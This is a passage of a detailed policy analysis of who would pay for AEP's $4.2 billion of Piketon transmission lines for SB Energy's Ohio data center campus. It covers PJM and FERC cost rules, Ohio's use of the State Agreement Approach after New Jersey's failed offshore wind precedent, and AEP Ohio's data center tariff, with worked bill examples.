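AEP's spending plans are stronger evidence. Its executives had said the project would go into the five-year plan once the companies signed. The $22 billion increase that Howland reported in October came as AEP began counting the campus as contracted load. The new plan runs through 2031, according to dpa-AFX's *AEP Announces $100 Bln Five-Year Capital Plan; Raises 2026 Earnings Outlook* (2026). The Piketon lines would account for about a fifth of the increase. Utilities show investors such plans mainly because they expect to earn a return on the spending, and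 AEP would earn almost nothing on lines that SB Energy had paid for in cash.

A long-term charge on lines that AEP owns still seems the most likely arrangement, although AEP Ohio's project page calls the lines "Customer-Funded Project Work", which sounds more like a cash payment in advance. Below that heading, the company only repeats that the customer has committed to paying for the investments, which could also describe a yearly charge. The companies could also combine the two methods, with SB Energy paying part in advance and the rest over time.

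If so, the contract has to specify how the formula treats the lines, because AEP's companies will otherwise include them along with everything else they own. The companies could leave the Piketon lines out and bill SB Energy separately, or include the lines and subtract SB Energy's payments from the total. Subtracting the payments protects other customers less, because their charge would rise automatically in any year SB Energy paid too little.

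### How the campus could lower other customers' bills

The campus could also help pay for AEP's existing lines. In the hypothetical zone from earlier, customers with 20 GW of demand share costs of $2 billion a year, or $100 per kilowatt. If SB Energy paid separately for the Piketon lines and also paid the ordinary charge on 10 GW, that charge would fall to $67 per kilowatt, and a household responsible for 3 kilowatts would save about $8 a month.

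The saving depends on the amount of demand for which SB Energy pays the ordinary charge. The table shows what other customers would pay per kilowatt each year if the campus paid for its lines separately, and what they would pay if AEP added the lines' $588 million to the shared cost.

| Campus demand that pays the ordinary charge | Lines paid for separately | Lines in the shared cost |
|---|---|---|
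| 10 GW | $67 | $86 |
| 5 GW | $80 | $104 |
| 1 GW | $95 | $123 |
| None | $100 | $129 |

In this example, other customers save money at 10 GW even if SB Energy never pays separately for the lines. They break even at about 5.9 GW. AEP could therefore include the cost of the lines in everyone's rates and still truthfully say that the campus had not raised those rates, as long as the campus paid the ordinary charge on most of its planned demand. But other customers would save much less than if SB Energy made both payments.

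FERC might not require SB Energy to pay both the full cost of the new lines and the ordinary transmission charge. It has traditionally objected when a utility charges one customer the full cost of an upgrade plus the average cost of the grid, though it has given operators such as PJM more latitude. SB Energy could agree to pay both, or it could ask for a credit by arguing that the new lines will be part of a network everyone uses. In the example, the ordinary charge on 10 GW would exceed the lines' $588 million. If SB Energy owed only the larger amount, other customers would be close to the $86 case.

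### Charges for a data center beside its own power plants

PJM's normal transmission charge depends on how much power a customer takes from the grid during the zone's peak hour of the year. A data center that gets its electricity from an on-site power plant takes less, so it can pay less, even if it relies on the grid whenever the plant breaks down.

AEP itself has argued that this is unfair. In 2024, it and the utility company Exelon told FERC that a plan to supply an Amazon data center directly from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant could shift as much as $140 million a year in costs to other customers. They argued that the data center would still depend on the grid but avoid much of the charge for it.

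In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer new types of transmission service for large customers located beside power plants. Under one of them, a customer reserves a fixed number of megawatts from the grid and pays for that amount. It must keep its use of the grid within that limit by running its own plant or shutting down some of its computers. This is fair if the customer can't exceed the limit, because PJM then doesn't have to plan for any demand above it.

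The campus could benefit greatly from such a service. With 10.4 GW of load and 10.2 GW of gas plants, it would need only about 0.2 GW from the grid when all the plants were running. If SB Energy reserved 1 GW to cover breakdowns, other customers in the example would pay $95 per kilowatt instead of $67. They would be no worse off than without the campus, but would lose most of the promised saving. If the shared cost included the $588 million for the lines, they would pay $123.

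Whether SB Energy could do this depends partly on how the gas plants connect to the grid. If they connect to AEP's network separately from the campus and sell their output into PJM's market, the campus would be an ordinary customer with 10 GW of demand. If the plants and campus share a connection, the campus could ask to pay for much less. The size of the lines suggests that AEP expects the campus to draw heavily on the grid at first, since power is due to flow in 2029 and construction of the site will take until about 2032. SB Energy could then use the grid less as it finishes the plants, and its contribution to the shared cost would fall if the charge were based on use.

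The campus could also lower its charge without a special service. SB Energy has agreed to cut its use or provide backup power in emergencies. PJM is most likely to ask for this on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, which is also when a zone tends to reach its peak for the year. If the charge followed PJM's normal method and the campus switched entirely to its own generators during that peak hour, it could avoid most of the next year's charge for the existing grid. A contract could prevent this by fixing the number of megawatts SB Energy pays for, regardless of how much the campus draws at the peak.

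## Ohio's request to plan the lines under PJM's State Agreement Approach

On June 15, 2026, Sarah J. Parrot, the Federal Energy Advocate at PUCO, wrote to PJM's chief executive, David E. Mills, asking PJM to plan the $4.2 billion of Piketon lines under the State Agreement Approach. Parrot's job is to represent Ohio's electricity customers before federal regulators. According to Marcellus Drilling News' *Ohio Uses NJ Wind Tool to Fast-Track Piketon Gas/AI Power Lines* (2026), the letter attracted no attention for nearly three months and surfaced only when PJM was about to brief its planning committee on the request.

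Under the State Agreement Approach, customers in the state that requests the lines pay for them, so the promise to Ohio households depends on another document that moves the cost to SB Energy.

### From a state's request to a charge on bills

The rules take up one section of PJM's Operating Agreement, the contract between PJM and its members. PJM's *Mutual Agreement to Terminate the Amended and Restated State Agreement Approach Agreement* (2026), a filing to FERC about New Jersey, describes the procedure as flexible enough to suit any policy a state wants to pursue.

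The state first asks PJM to plan lines that would help it carry out a public policy. It does not have to show that the lines would fix a reliability problem, improve grid operations or lower market costs. This saves time, but it also means nobody has to establish whether existing customers need the lines.

PJM and the state then sign an agreement, which PJM files at FERC, and PJM studies the options. The state chooses which projects to sponsor, and can presumably choose none, since the procedure is voluntary. The companies that own PJM's transmission lines file a schedule at FERC for dividing up the cost. Once FERC has accepted the schedule and PJM's board has added the projects to the regional plan, the owners can build the lines and charge for them.

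Under the Operating Agreement, all the costs "shall be recovered from customers in a state(s)" that has accepted responsibility for the lines. This protects customers in Maryland and Kentucky, which have not accepted responsibility, but an Ohio household could still have to help pay for lines serving an Ohio data center because both are customers in the state.

### New Jersey's offshore wind lines

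New Jersey is the main precedent. It wanted 7,500 megawatts of offshore wind by 2035 and needed lines to carry the power inland. Its Board of Public Utilities started the process in November 2020, PJM invited competing proposals in April 2021, and in October 2022 the board chose a plan of 58 projects costing about $1 billion. The plan centered on a new substation where three wind farms would connect. PJM also set aside 4,890 megawatts of grid capacity for the wind farms the state selected.

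FERC accepted a schedule that divided the cost each year among New Jersey's "network customers" in proportion to their demand. These customers are mostly utilities and other suppliers that buy transmission service for households and businesses and pass the cost on to them. The state's electricity users were therefore paying for lines that the wind developers needed.

The board had picked four wind farms totalling 6,400 megawatts in the two rounds of awards that the agreement covered, but all four then failed. The Danish company Ørsted dropped one in October 2023, and the developers of two others withdrew in August and November 2025. The parent company of the fourth has agreed with the US Interior Department not to pursue it.

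In August 2025 the board asked PJM to postpone the lines by two and a half years, to January 2033. But the agreement had no provision for delay (McGill 2026, *Termination of New Jersey State Agreement Approach Agreement*), so any postponement required an amendment and FERC's approval. After months of talks, New Jersey gave up on postponing the lines and agreed with PJM in April 2026 to end the arrangement, and FERC approved the termination.

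The table combines McGill's cost estimates with the outcomes in PJM's *Termination of SAA With New Jersey* (2026).

| What happened | Projects | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled under the termination agreement | 42 | $1,044 million |
| Cancelled earlier | 10 | $57 million |
| Already finished | 3 | $5 million |
| Kept because other power projects rely on them | 2 | $41 million |
| Kept because it also serves a reliability need | 1 | $76 million (New Jersey's part) |

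New Jersey customers still owe whatever the developers prudently spent on the cancelled lines. Brian Lipman, who represents the state's ratepayers, thought the bill for unfinished work could be $400 million to $500 million, according to a news article republished by Saving Seafood (2026), a fishing industry site. That would be roughly 40 to 50 percent of the estimated cost of the 42 projects. The developers must justify their spending in rate cases at FERC, so the final figure could be lower.

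Developers of unrelated power plants had come to depend on two of the projects that New Jersey could not cancel, so PJM kept them, and New Jersey customers pay their full cost. If other generators made plans around the Piketon lines, Ohio might likewise be unable to cancel a line it no longer wanted.

New Jersey's experience also shows that the protection for other states is incomplete. PJM expanded one substation to fix a separate reliability problem, and customers across the region now pay 26.73 percent of its cost, or about $28 million. If the cancellations cause new reliability problems, PJM will fix them through its ordinary planning process, which can spread costs across state lines. Customers outside Ohio could face similar charges if PJM found a regional use for a Piketon line or if a cancellation caused a reliability problem.

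### The Ohio request and the study agreement

Ohio made its request while FERC was still considering whether to let New Jersey out of its agreement. Parrot's letter came eight days before FERC's deadline for that decision. PJM's *Transmission Expansion Advisory Committee Agenda* (2026) lists Susan McGill, the PJM manager who had presented the New Jersey termination in May, as the presenter of Ohio's request on September 8. PJM's staff therefore knew in detail how such an agreement could go wrong.

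PJM filed a signed study agreement at FERC on October 13, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *SoftBank Ohio Gas Plants Get Express Lane Around PJM's Clogged Queue* (2026). FERC normally has 60 days to act on this kind of rate filing, so its deadline would fall in mid-December. It does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The filing covers roughly 10 GW of data centers, the same as in March, and about 10.2 GW of gas plants, as Howland reported. In March, the project included 9.2 GW of gas plants and 0.8 GW of other generation. The simplest explanation for the increase in gas is that SB Energy now plans to use it for the other 0.8 GW too. The remaining 0.2 GW could come from rounding or a different way of rating the turbines, since a gas turbine produces more power in cold weather than in hot. The plants would use 77 GE Vernova turbines averaging about 132 MW each.

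Signing a study agreement probably did not commit Ohio customers to pay for anything. In New Jersey, the first agreement came nine months before the board chose its projects, and dividing the costs required a separate filing. If Ohio follows the same sequence, PUCO can wait for PJM's results before deciding whether to sponsor the lines.

Ohio may not have much time. New Jersey took about 25 months to get from its request to approval by PJM's board. At that pace, Ohio would have approval in July 2028, and power is due to flow to the campus in 2029. AEP Ohio's affiliate has already asked the state to approve a route for one of the lines, so it seems to expect a faster result.

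Ohio's process also started with less scrutiny. New Jersey's board opened its case with a formal order, and PJM then asked developers to compete. Ohio's request began with a letter, and by then AEP Ohio was already the builder and the price was $4.2 billion. A competition might have produced a cheaper design, but it would have taken time, and AEP may have been the likely winner anyway because it knows its own 765-kilovolt system. The lack of competition mostly affects SB Energy if it pays the whole cost, but if it doesn't, Ohio customers could pay a price set without competing bids.

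Opponents could also object that the Piketon lines do not serve a public policy the way New Jersey's lines did. New Jersey had a numerical target for wind power, whereas the Piketon lines would serve one private development. The procedure is broad enough that FERC may accept economic development or new power supply as Ohio's policy. But the more Ohio relies on benefits to the whole state, the easier it is to argue that the whole state should pay.

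### Who in Ohio would pay

If Ohio copied New Jersey's schedule, the campus would pay for only a small part of its own lines. The table uses the $588 million first-year cost from the earlier example, a peak demand of 29.1 GW for the rest of Ohio (the state's peak in 2023), and, as before, a household responsible for 3 kilowatts of that peak.

| Campus demand counted in the schedule | Campus's share of the cost | Monthly cost to a household |
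|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $5.05 |
| 1 GW | 3% | $4.88 |
| 5 GW | 15% | $4.31 |
| 10 GW | 26% | $3.76 |

Even with the campus at full size, other customers would pay almost three-quarters of the cost. They would pay nearly all of it in the early years, when the campus used little power. Customers around Cleveland, Cincinnati and Dayton would also pay, although their own utilities are not building the lines. An AEP Ohio household would pay less than the $7.40 a month it would owe if AEP spread the cost across its own zone, because more Ohioans would share it.

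Households could not avoid the charge by changing suppliers, because PUCO has made AEP Ohio's Basic Transmission Cost Rider "nonbypassable". The Ohio Supreme Court upheld that decision in August 2025, according to Bond Case Briefs' *In re Application of Ohio Power Company* (2025).

The State Agreement Approach could also relieve SB Energy of costs that it would otherwise owe as the developer of the gas plants. PJM's 2025 regional plan includes $148.4 million in Ohio grid upgrades that such developers must pay for (PJM, 2026). Some of the work at Piketon might have counted as such an upgrade. If that work were part of a state-sponsored project, Ohio would be responsible for the cost by default, just as New Jersey customers paid for lines that the state's wind farms needed.

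Parrot could have stated in the letter that Ohio was requesting the lines only if SB Energy paid for them. That would have been useful evidence of Ohio's intent, but it would not have bound SB Energy, which did not write the letter. A condition in the agreement between PJM and Ohio would be stronger. For example, the condition could make Ohio responsible for a line only after SB Energy had signed a contract to pay for it and provided security.

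The cost schedule could protect customers more directly by assigning the entire cost to the campus's demand. The Operating Agreement seems to allow this, since the campus would be a customer in Ohio, but FERC would have to find the arrangement fair. PJM would normally bill the company that takes transmission service for the campus. If that company were AEP Ohio, PUCO would have to make sure AEP Ohio charged SB Energy instead of putting the cost in the rider.

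PUCO can't file such a schedule itself. PJM's transmission owners filed New Jersey's, and AEP is one of the largest of them. OPSI, an association of the region's state regulators, complained in its *Pre-Conference Comments of the Organization of PJM States, Inc* (2026) that its members are accountable for "outcomes they have little power to formally shape". Changing the underlying cost rule would be even harder, because PJM can't propose a change to the Operating Agreement without a two-thirds vote of its members.

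SB Energy could instead pay AEP under a separate contract while the schedule continued to charge all of Ohio. Other customers, including those served by other utilities, would then need a credit for the full amount. Consumer advocates are already worried about such arrangements. In July 2026 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked FERC to clarify which costs data centers must cover under "cost-recovery agreements" and to ensure that the payments promptly reach the customers who bore those costs. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel joined the filing. The Maryland office also argued that FERC was relying on state regulators to use powers they do not clearly have.

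A schedule that charges only the campus would be safer for households, because a credit lasts only as long as SB Energy keeps paying.

Ohio officials have said they want to protect other customers. Governor Mike DeWine (2026) told PJM in February that Ohio was bringing more energy to the grid "while protecting other ratepayers from the associated costs". According to PUCO, its chair, Jenifer French, said in August that the state was "fully committed" to shielding customers from the added costs of data centers. These statements make Ohio less likely to knowingly accept New Jersey's terms, but they don't assign the cost of any line.

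A month before receiving Parrot's letter, PJM's chief executive wrote to several governors about a planned emergency purchase of new power supply. Mills (2026) warned that without "appropriate safeguards" the costs could fall on other consumers under a state's existing rules. The same could happen with the Piketon lines, although they fall under a different program. PUCO will have the most bargaining power before it agrees to sponsor the lines, because after that AEP can start spending money that Ohio customers may have to repay even if the campus fails.

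### The gas plants' place in the connection queue

The study agreement also lets the gas plants skip PJM's interconnection queue, the line of power projects waiting for permission to connect. PJM studies these projects in batches and tells each developer which upgrades it must pay for. In June, according to FERC (2026), PJM was still working on one batch, with final agreements due by February 26, 2027, and had begun the next. Applications for the next batch had closed on April 27, seven weeks before Parrot's letter. Unless SB Energy had already applied, it would have had to wait for a later batch to connect through the queue.

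PJM has a separate fast track for plants that are nearly ready to build, but it would not suit most of the Piketon plants. PJM will accept up to 10 requests a year for two years, and each project must supply at least 250 MW and be able to run within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). SB Energy's first turbines might meet that deadline, but construction of the campus is due to continue until about 2032. SB Energy's plants are also almost five times as large as all the projects PJM approved in October, which totalled 2.1 GW (Howland, 2026, *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power*).

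The priority also goes further than what New Jersey got. PJM reserved room on the grid for New Jersey's wind farms, but the wind farms still had to go through PJM's normal interconnection process.

The best argument for letting the gas plants go first is that the campus could otherwise be ready before them, at a time when PJM describes the region's supply as extraordinarily tight. Studying the plants and the campus together should also show more accurately which lines they need, because much of the power would never leave the area. PJM wants to make joint studies normal practice. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November PJM proposed a single one-year review for large customers and power plants. But if FERC approves that plan, a special route for one project will be harder to justify.

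PJM had earlier proposed a faster, 10-month review for state-sponsored power plants, according to a newsletter from Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group. The review was intended to complement the State Agreement Approach. To qualify, state-sponsored plants would also have had to be ready to build and meet strict criteria.

The argument against priority is that it can make other projects slower or more expensive. Suppose a line in southern Ohio has room for another 500 megawatts, and a solar developer has been waiting to use it. If PJM gives that room to the gas plants, the solar developer may have to pay for a new line or abandon the project. PJM was studying 41.8 GW of proposed capacity in Ohio alone, so many developers could lose out. Some might have supplied cheaper power, and delaying them could raise other customers' bills even if SB Energy paid for every Piketon line.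 The new 765-kilovolt lines could also create room for these developers, and PJM's study should show which effect is larger.

PJM itself made a similar argument about fairness in June, when the developer of a $2 billion gas plant, Advanced Power Services, wanted to change its project during an earlier fast-track review. The company blamed a turbine shortage. PJM objected that a waiver would be unfair to other developers (Howland, 2026, *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*). FERC refused the waiver because it could harm those developers, Howland (2026) reported in July in *FERC denies waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in PJM’s fast-track review*. Four months after its objection, PJM filed an agreement that moves 10.2 GW of gas plants ahead of other developers. Advanced Power wanted an exception to the rules under which it had entered the review, whereas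 Ohio is using a procedure with few fixed rules. But the possible harm to other developers is much the same, and the Piketon project is far larger.

The risk is greatest if SB Energy keeps its place and then builds late. New Jersey's wind farms had to enter PJM's process within two years of their awards to claim the grid capacity reserved for them. But the state planned to keep making awards until 2027, so PJM was still holding the 4,890 megawatts in early 2026, when no selected wind farm was actively seeking a connection. Ohio and PJM could reduce this risk by setting a construction deadline for each group of SB Energy's turbines and releasing that group's share of the capacity if the company missed the deadline.

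## How Ohio regulators charge large data centers

The campus will also need a contract for retail electric service, whatever PJM and FERC decide about the Piketon lines, and PUCO controls the terms AEP Ohio can offer. Since July 2025, the utility has had a separate tariff (a published set of prices and conditions) for large data centers, called Schedule DCT. Its main feature is a minimum demand charge, which makes a data center pay for most of the capacity it has reserved, even if it doesn't use it.

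### From the application to the order

AEP Ohio applied for the tariff on May 14, 2024. It had already stopped signing contracts with new data centers in central Ohio because the lines into the area could not carry enough power. Kamran Ali, an AEP planning executive, testified that central Ohio had a peak demand of about 4,000 MW in 2023 and that AEP had agreed to connect data centers needing another 4,000 MW by 2030. Developers had proposed a further 30,000 MW (Evans, 2025, *Ohio regulators turn down appeal, OK utility’s data center billing plan*). If AEP built lines for all the proposed data centers and most never opened, the stranded costs could be very large.

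AEP Ohio first proposed stricter terms than those in the final tariff. It wanted data centers to pay for 90 to 95 percent of their projected demand for their first 10 years, according to RTO Insider's *AEP Ohio Asks PUCO for Data Center-specific Tariffs*. It also wanted special terms for cryptocurrency miners and mobile data centers as small as 1 MW, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *OMA Energy Weekly Briefing* (2024). The final tariff applies the same 25 MW threshold to miners and mobile data centers as to other data centers.

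On October 10, 2024, the data center companies and their allies filed a settlement without AEP Ohio. PUCO lists 13 signatories: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Data Services, Meta's affiliate Sidecat, the Data Center Coalition, the Ohio Blockchain Council, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association Energy Group, the Ohio Energy Leadership Council, the Retail Energy Supply Association, Constellation Energy, Enchanted Rock, Interstate Gas Supply and One Power. AEP Ohio responded on October 23 with a competing settlement. PUCO's staff, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the Ohio Energy Group, Walmart and Ohio Partners for Affordable Energy also signed it.

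The data center companies' proposal would have applied to any customer requesting more than 50 MW at one site, whatever its business. It would have exempted projects that existing equipment could serve, according to Business First, a Columbus business newspaper. It also had lower minimum charges, a more gradual ramp-up and easier exit terms. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, noted that most of the parties in the case had signed it. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that the Consumers' Counsel called it "pro-industry, anti-consumer".

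After hearings in December and January, PUCO adopted AEP Ohio's settlement on July 9, 2025, in case 24-508-EL-ATA. The vote was 5–0, according to PUCO's minutes (2025). The commissioners changed one provision, so that the finances of a data center's financial sponsor count toward the credit test only if the sponsor also signs the contract. They also told AEP Ohio to resume connecting new data centers, and the tariff took effect on July 23.

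### Whether data centers should have their own rules

The commissioners thought the tariff would make developers more careful about how much power they requested. A developer who pays nothing for reserving too much has an incentive to reserve 1,000 MW when it may need only 300. According to *Data centers, not Ohioans, to pay grid upgrade costs* (Zuckerman, 2025), the commissioners described "a real, pending transmission constraint concern" and expected better estimates to lead to a grid of the right size.

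In August 2025, the data center companies asked PUCO to reconsider, objecting mainly that the tariff discriminates against them. The Data Center Coalition called the settlement "a knee-jerk, reactive response" that unlawfully treated its members differently because of their line of business. It added that AEP had presented no formal study showing that the tariff would charge costs to the customers who caused them. PUCO refused in September, as Evans reported, and repeated that data centers warranted a separate tariff because of "actual, material differences" in the service they need.

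The discrimination argument has some force, because a line costs the same whether it serves a data center or a factory. AEP Ohio finished its Green Chapel Substation for Intel's chip factories in central Ohio in 2025, but the factories were delayed and Intel did not yet need all of the substation's capacity. The tariff addresses this risk but would not have applied to Intel, because it is a manufacturer. However, no other industry was asking AEP Ohio for 30,000 MW. A rule for all large customers would have protected households at least as well if it had kept the same minimum charges, but the companies' alternative would have lowered them.

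The Ohio Manufacturers' Association took the dispute to the Ohio Supreme Court on November 3, 2025 (case 2025-1458). Its members are not data centers, but it fears that utilities will use PUCO's decision as a precedent for special charges on factories. The association's president said PUCO had "rigged the scales", according to Mahoning Matters. Large power users were divided. Walmart and the Ohio Energy Group had signed AEP Ohio's settlement.

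The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) opposes the tariff on economic grounds. The institute, a free-market think tank in Columbus, warned that the minimum charge, long contracts and exit penalties could drive data centers to other states. Ohio would then lose jobs and tax revenue. Electricity customers could also pay more, since a data center that went elsewhere would not help pay for the existing grid.

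The Consumers' Counsel defended the tariff in a brief on March 24, 2026, according to Scioto Post (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. It upheld AEP Ohio's transmission rider in 2025 because the challenger had not shown that PUCO made an error justifying reversal, and the manufacturers face a similar burden. If they win, PUCO may have to rewrite the tariff before the campus opens, which could change any protection that SB Energy accepted only because the tariff required it.

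### What a new data center has to accept

The table summarizes Schedule DCT as it stood in the September 2026 tariff book of AEP Ohio (2026).

| Subject | Terms for a new data center |
|---|---|
| Size | Monthly peak demand above 25 MW, at one site or added up across affiliated companies' sites |
| Contract length | The ramp-up period plus at least eight years |
| Ramp-up period | No more than four years, with at least 50, 65, 80 and 90 percent of full capacity reserved in successive years |
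| Minimum demand | For large sites, 85 percent of reserved capacity |
| Early exit | After five full years beyond the ramp-up, for a fee of 36 months of minimum charges |
| Land | A specific site that the customer owns or has the exclusive right to use |
| Collateral | Half of the minimum charges for the whole contract, unless the customer passes a financial test |

Leaving early saves a data center little. One with a four-year ramp-up can leave after year nine, but it must pay a fee equal to three more years of minimum charges, which covers the rest of its 12-year contract. A data center that wants to shrink may do better by transferring part of its reserved capacity. According to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a web page for developers, a customer can ask the utility to assign up to a quarter of its capacity to another data center. The new customer must provide its own collateral, and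 the transfer must not leave other ratepayers with stranded costs.

A customer can avoid posting collateral if it has credit ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, and cash worth more than 10 times the collateral. A parent company that passes the same test can guarantee the full amount instead. Otherwise the customer must provide cash or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the customer doesn't. The required collateral falls by one year's minimum charges for each year the customer takes service and pays on time.

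Unless AEP Ohio agrees otherwise, a developer that signs a contract but never opens its data center owes charges on its full reserved capacity for every month of the initial term. This leaves it worse off than a developer that opens and uses little power. Under a separate letter of agreement, the developer must reimburse AEP Ohio for construction if, before the planned start of service, it cancels or delays by more than a year.

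Under the settlement, AEP Ohio must record money from exit fees and seized collateral as owed to customers, with interest at its average cost of capital, and propose a way to return it. Power Magazine reported that PUCO would have to approve the proposal and that the benefit would go to retail customers over the remaining term of the data center's contract. Customers of village utilities and rural cooperatives, who may also have helped pay for the lines, are not AEP Ohio's retail customers.

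### The minimum bill

Each month AEP Ohio works out how many kilowatts to charge for, using the highest of three figures:

B = max(U, 0.85H, M)

B is the billed demand, U is the data center's highest demand that month, H is its highest billed demand in the previous 11 months, and M is a minimum that depends on the data center's reserved capacity, C. For sites above about 117 MW, M is 85 percent of C. The percentage is lower for smaller sites. For example, a 75 MW data center has a minimum of 57.5 MW, or 77 percent. During the ramp-up, AEP Ohio applies the 85 percent to the capacity reserved for that year.

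The minimum monthly bill is then

Bill = F + tB

where F is the fixed monthly charge and t is the total of the charges per kilowatt. For a new data center connected directly to the transmission system, F is $26,800. Such a customer pays no base distribution charge per kilowatt, so transmission is the important part of t. Data centers on lower-voltage lines also pay $8.08 or $9.05 per kilowatt a month for distribution.

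For a data center that has reserved 1,000 MW, has finished its ramp-up and uses 300 MW, M is 850 MW. AEP Ohio bills it for 850 MW and would bill it for more only if its demand went above that. The table shows the yearly transmission charge at $100 per kilowatt, the price in the hypothetical zone used earlier. It also includes the older rule that AEP Ohio still applies to data centers that signed up before the tariff took effect.

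| Rule | Billed demand | Transmission charge per year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual use only | 300 MW | $30 million |
| 60 percent minimum, for existing data centers | 600 MW | $60 million |
| 85 percent minimum, for new data centers | 850 MW | $85 million |

The extra $55 million a year from the 85 percent minimum would reduce what AEP Ohio needed to collect from its other customers. Over a 12-year contract with the slowest permitted ramp-up, the minimum transmission charges would total about $920 million, and the collateral would be about $460 million.

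The minimum does not cover the power itself. A data center that buys from a competitive supplier pays for generation under a private contract. If it uses 300 MW, the tariff does not require it to buy power for the other 550 MW. Charges per kilowatt-hour also depend on how much it uses. The minimum therefore does not protect the owner of a power plant built for a data center if the plant loses that customer.

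The tariff also does not charge a data center for the specific lines built to serve it. The data center pays the ordinary transmission rate on at least 85 percent of its reserved capacity, so other customers still pay part of the cost of unusually expensive lines.

### How much demand was real

The 30,000 MW of proposals shrank quickly once developers had to commit money. They had until September 8, 2025, to request a formal study and pay a fee of $10,000 to $100,000. AEP Ohio received requests for 36 sites totalling 13,022.7 MW. Developers then signed contracts for only about 5,700 MW, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. That was about a fifth of the original figure but more than half of the utility's recent peak demand of 8,000 to 10,500 MW.

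AEP Ohio presented this as a success, saying in a press release that the tariff had filtered out speculative projects "as the tariff was designed to do" (quoted in The Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026). The manufacturers concluded instead that the utility had exaggerated demand from the start and counted some projects twice.

Both could be right about the drop to 13,000 MW. A $100,000 fee is trivial for a developer planning a billion-dollar building, so most of the projects that dropped out at that stage were probably duplicates or had little chance of being built. Some developers may also have disliked the tariff's terms. The drop to 5,700 MW is harder to interpret because by then AEP Ohio had also told developers how long they would have to wait.

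The wait came from the study, whose results AEP Ohio (2025) sent to customers in a November 7 letter. AEP's engineers added all the proposed data centers to a computer model of the 2030 grid. They checked for overloaded equipment and low voltage if any one line or transformer failed, and again if a second one failed after the grid had adjusted to the first. They found that AEP Ohio could not reliably serve any of the 13,022.7 MW until a large regional project was finished, in about the last quarter of 2031.

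| Data centers in the study | Demand | Estimated start of service |
|---|---|---|
| Central Ohio, earlier in the queue | 5,454.5 MW | Late 2031 |
| Outside central Ohio | 3,215 MW | Late 2031 |
| Central Ohio, later in the queue | 4,353.2 MW | 2033, after another regional project |

These dates depended on PJM choosing either a 765-kilovolt line from Indiana to central Ohio that an AEP affiliate had proposed or something comparable. The engineers also assumed there would be enough power plants. AEP Ohio warned that a generation shortage could limit how much of the demand it could serve.

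The study came four months after the order, but it supports PUCO's view that central Ohio had too little transmission capacity. It is weaker evidence of how many lines Ohio needs, because the engineers modelled 13,000 MW and developers signed for less than half of that.

The study did not include the campus, at least not at close to full size, since all the sites outside central Ohio totaled only 3,215 MW. AEP Ohio expects to deliver the campus's first power in 2029, about two years before the other sites. The campus would have its own new lines, which may explain the difference, but PJM will have to study whether those lines can work without the regional upgrades the other sites are waiting for.

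The minimum charge has also led to a dispute over demand forecasts. Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast* reports that the manufacturers accused AEP Ohio of treating the 85 percent minimum as expected demand and said its 13 GW forecast was at least 3.3 GW too high. In the example above, AEP Ohio would bill for 850 MW while the grid had to supply 300 MW, so a forecast based on the billed amount would lead PJM to buy far too much capacity. In February 2026 FERC denied an AEP request related to the capacity market, and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Federal Decision Raises New Questions About Data Center Forecasts, Utility Planning Assumptions* (2026) presents the ruling as a reason to examine such forecasts more closely. The minimum charge should reduce this problem over time because it discourages developers from reserving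 power they won't use.

### Data centers that return to default service

The July 2025 tariff did not stop a data center from moving to the default service that AEP Ohio buys for households. According to Ford (2026) in *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs*, AEP Ohio asked for a remedy, and PUCO responded on August 5, 2026 with an order (case 26-113-EL-ATA) requiring 180 days' notice and separate power purchases.

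The order also covers customers that signed up before the 2025 tariff and new data centers that want default service from their first day. The full cost assigned to the data center includes both the power and the cost of running the separate purchase.

Six months' notice is impossible if a supplier suddenly goes bankrupt. In that case, AEP Ohio must obtain collateral from the data center and buy power for it on PJM's spot market until it can arrange a separate purchase. If a 1,000 MW data center lost its supplier during a cold week when spot power cost $200 per megawatt-hour, the data center would owe $4.8 million a day for energy. AEP Ohio takes on no obligation to buy capacity for a returning customer.

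The weakness in these procedures is that AEP Ohio would ask for collateral when it already had to supply the power, and a data center whose supplier had just failed might be short of money itself. This matters more for the campus than for most customers because SB Energy plans to own both the data centers and the plants that supply them, so financial trouble at the company could affect both at once. PUCO could still require security in advance, since it described the procedures as interim.

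### Tariff or special contract for the campus

Schedule DCT should apply to the campus as written unless PUCO approves something else. It covers any new data center above 25 MW that takes service from AEP Ohio, and Piketon is on the list of communities in the utility's tariff book. AEP Ohio's staff have no authority to change the terms by private agreement.

SB Energy's cost would depend mostly on how much capacity it reserved. The next table again assumes a charge of $100 per kilowatt and shows the minimum the company would pay after the ramp-up.

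| Capacity reserved | Minimum demand | Minimum transmission charge per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4 GW, for the whole campus | 8.84 GW | $884 million |
| 2 GW, for an early phase | 1.7 GW | $170 million |
| 1 GW, as backup for its own plants | 0.85 GW | $85 million |

If SB Energy reserved power for the whole campus at once, the tariff would require it to pay for at least 4.4 GW in the first year of service, when most of the buildings would still be under construction. Its minimum transmission charges would total about $9.6 billion over 12 years. The collateral would be $4.8 billion, which is more than the estimated cost of the Piketon lines and about 10 times what AEP's practice in Texas would imply for a customer of this size. To avoid the collateral, SB Energy or a guarantor would need the required credit ratings and more than $48 billion in cash.

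SB Energy could reduce these amounts by signing a separate contract for each phase. The tariff allows a customer to hold several contracts and bases the minimum charge on their combined capacity. But AEP would be building lines for 10 GW, while the minimum charge would apply only to the phases SB Energy had signed for.

SB Energy could also subtract the output of its own power plants from the capacity it reserves with AEP Ohio. The tariff allows this if the plants are on the data center's side of the meter and the data center has equipment that instantly cuts its demand if they fail. With 10.2 GW of plants, SB Energy might reserve 1 GW or less. At 1 GW, its minimum payment would be far below the $588 million a year that the lines might cost.

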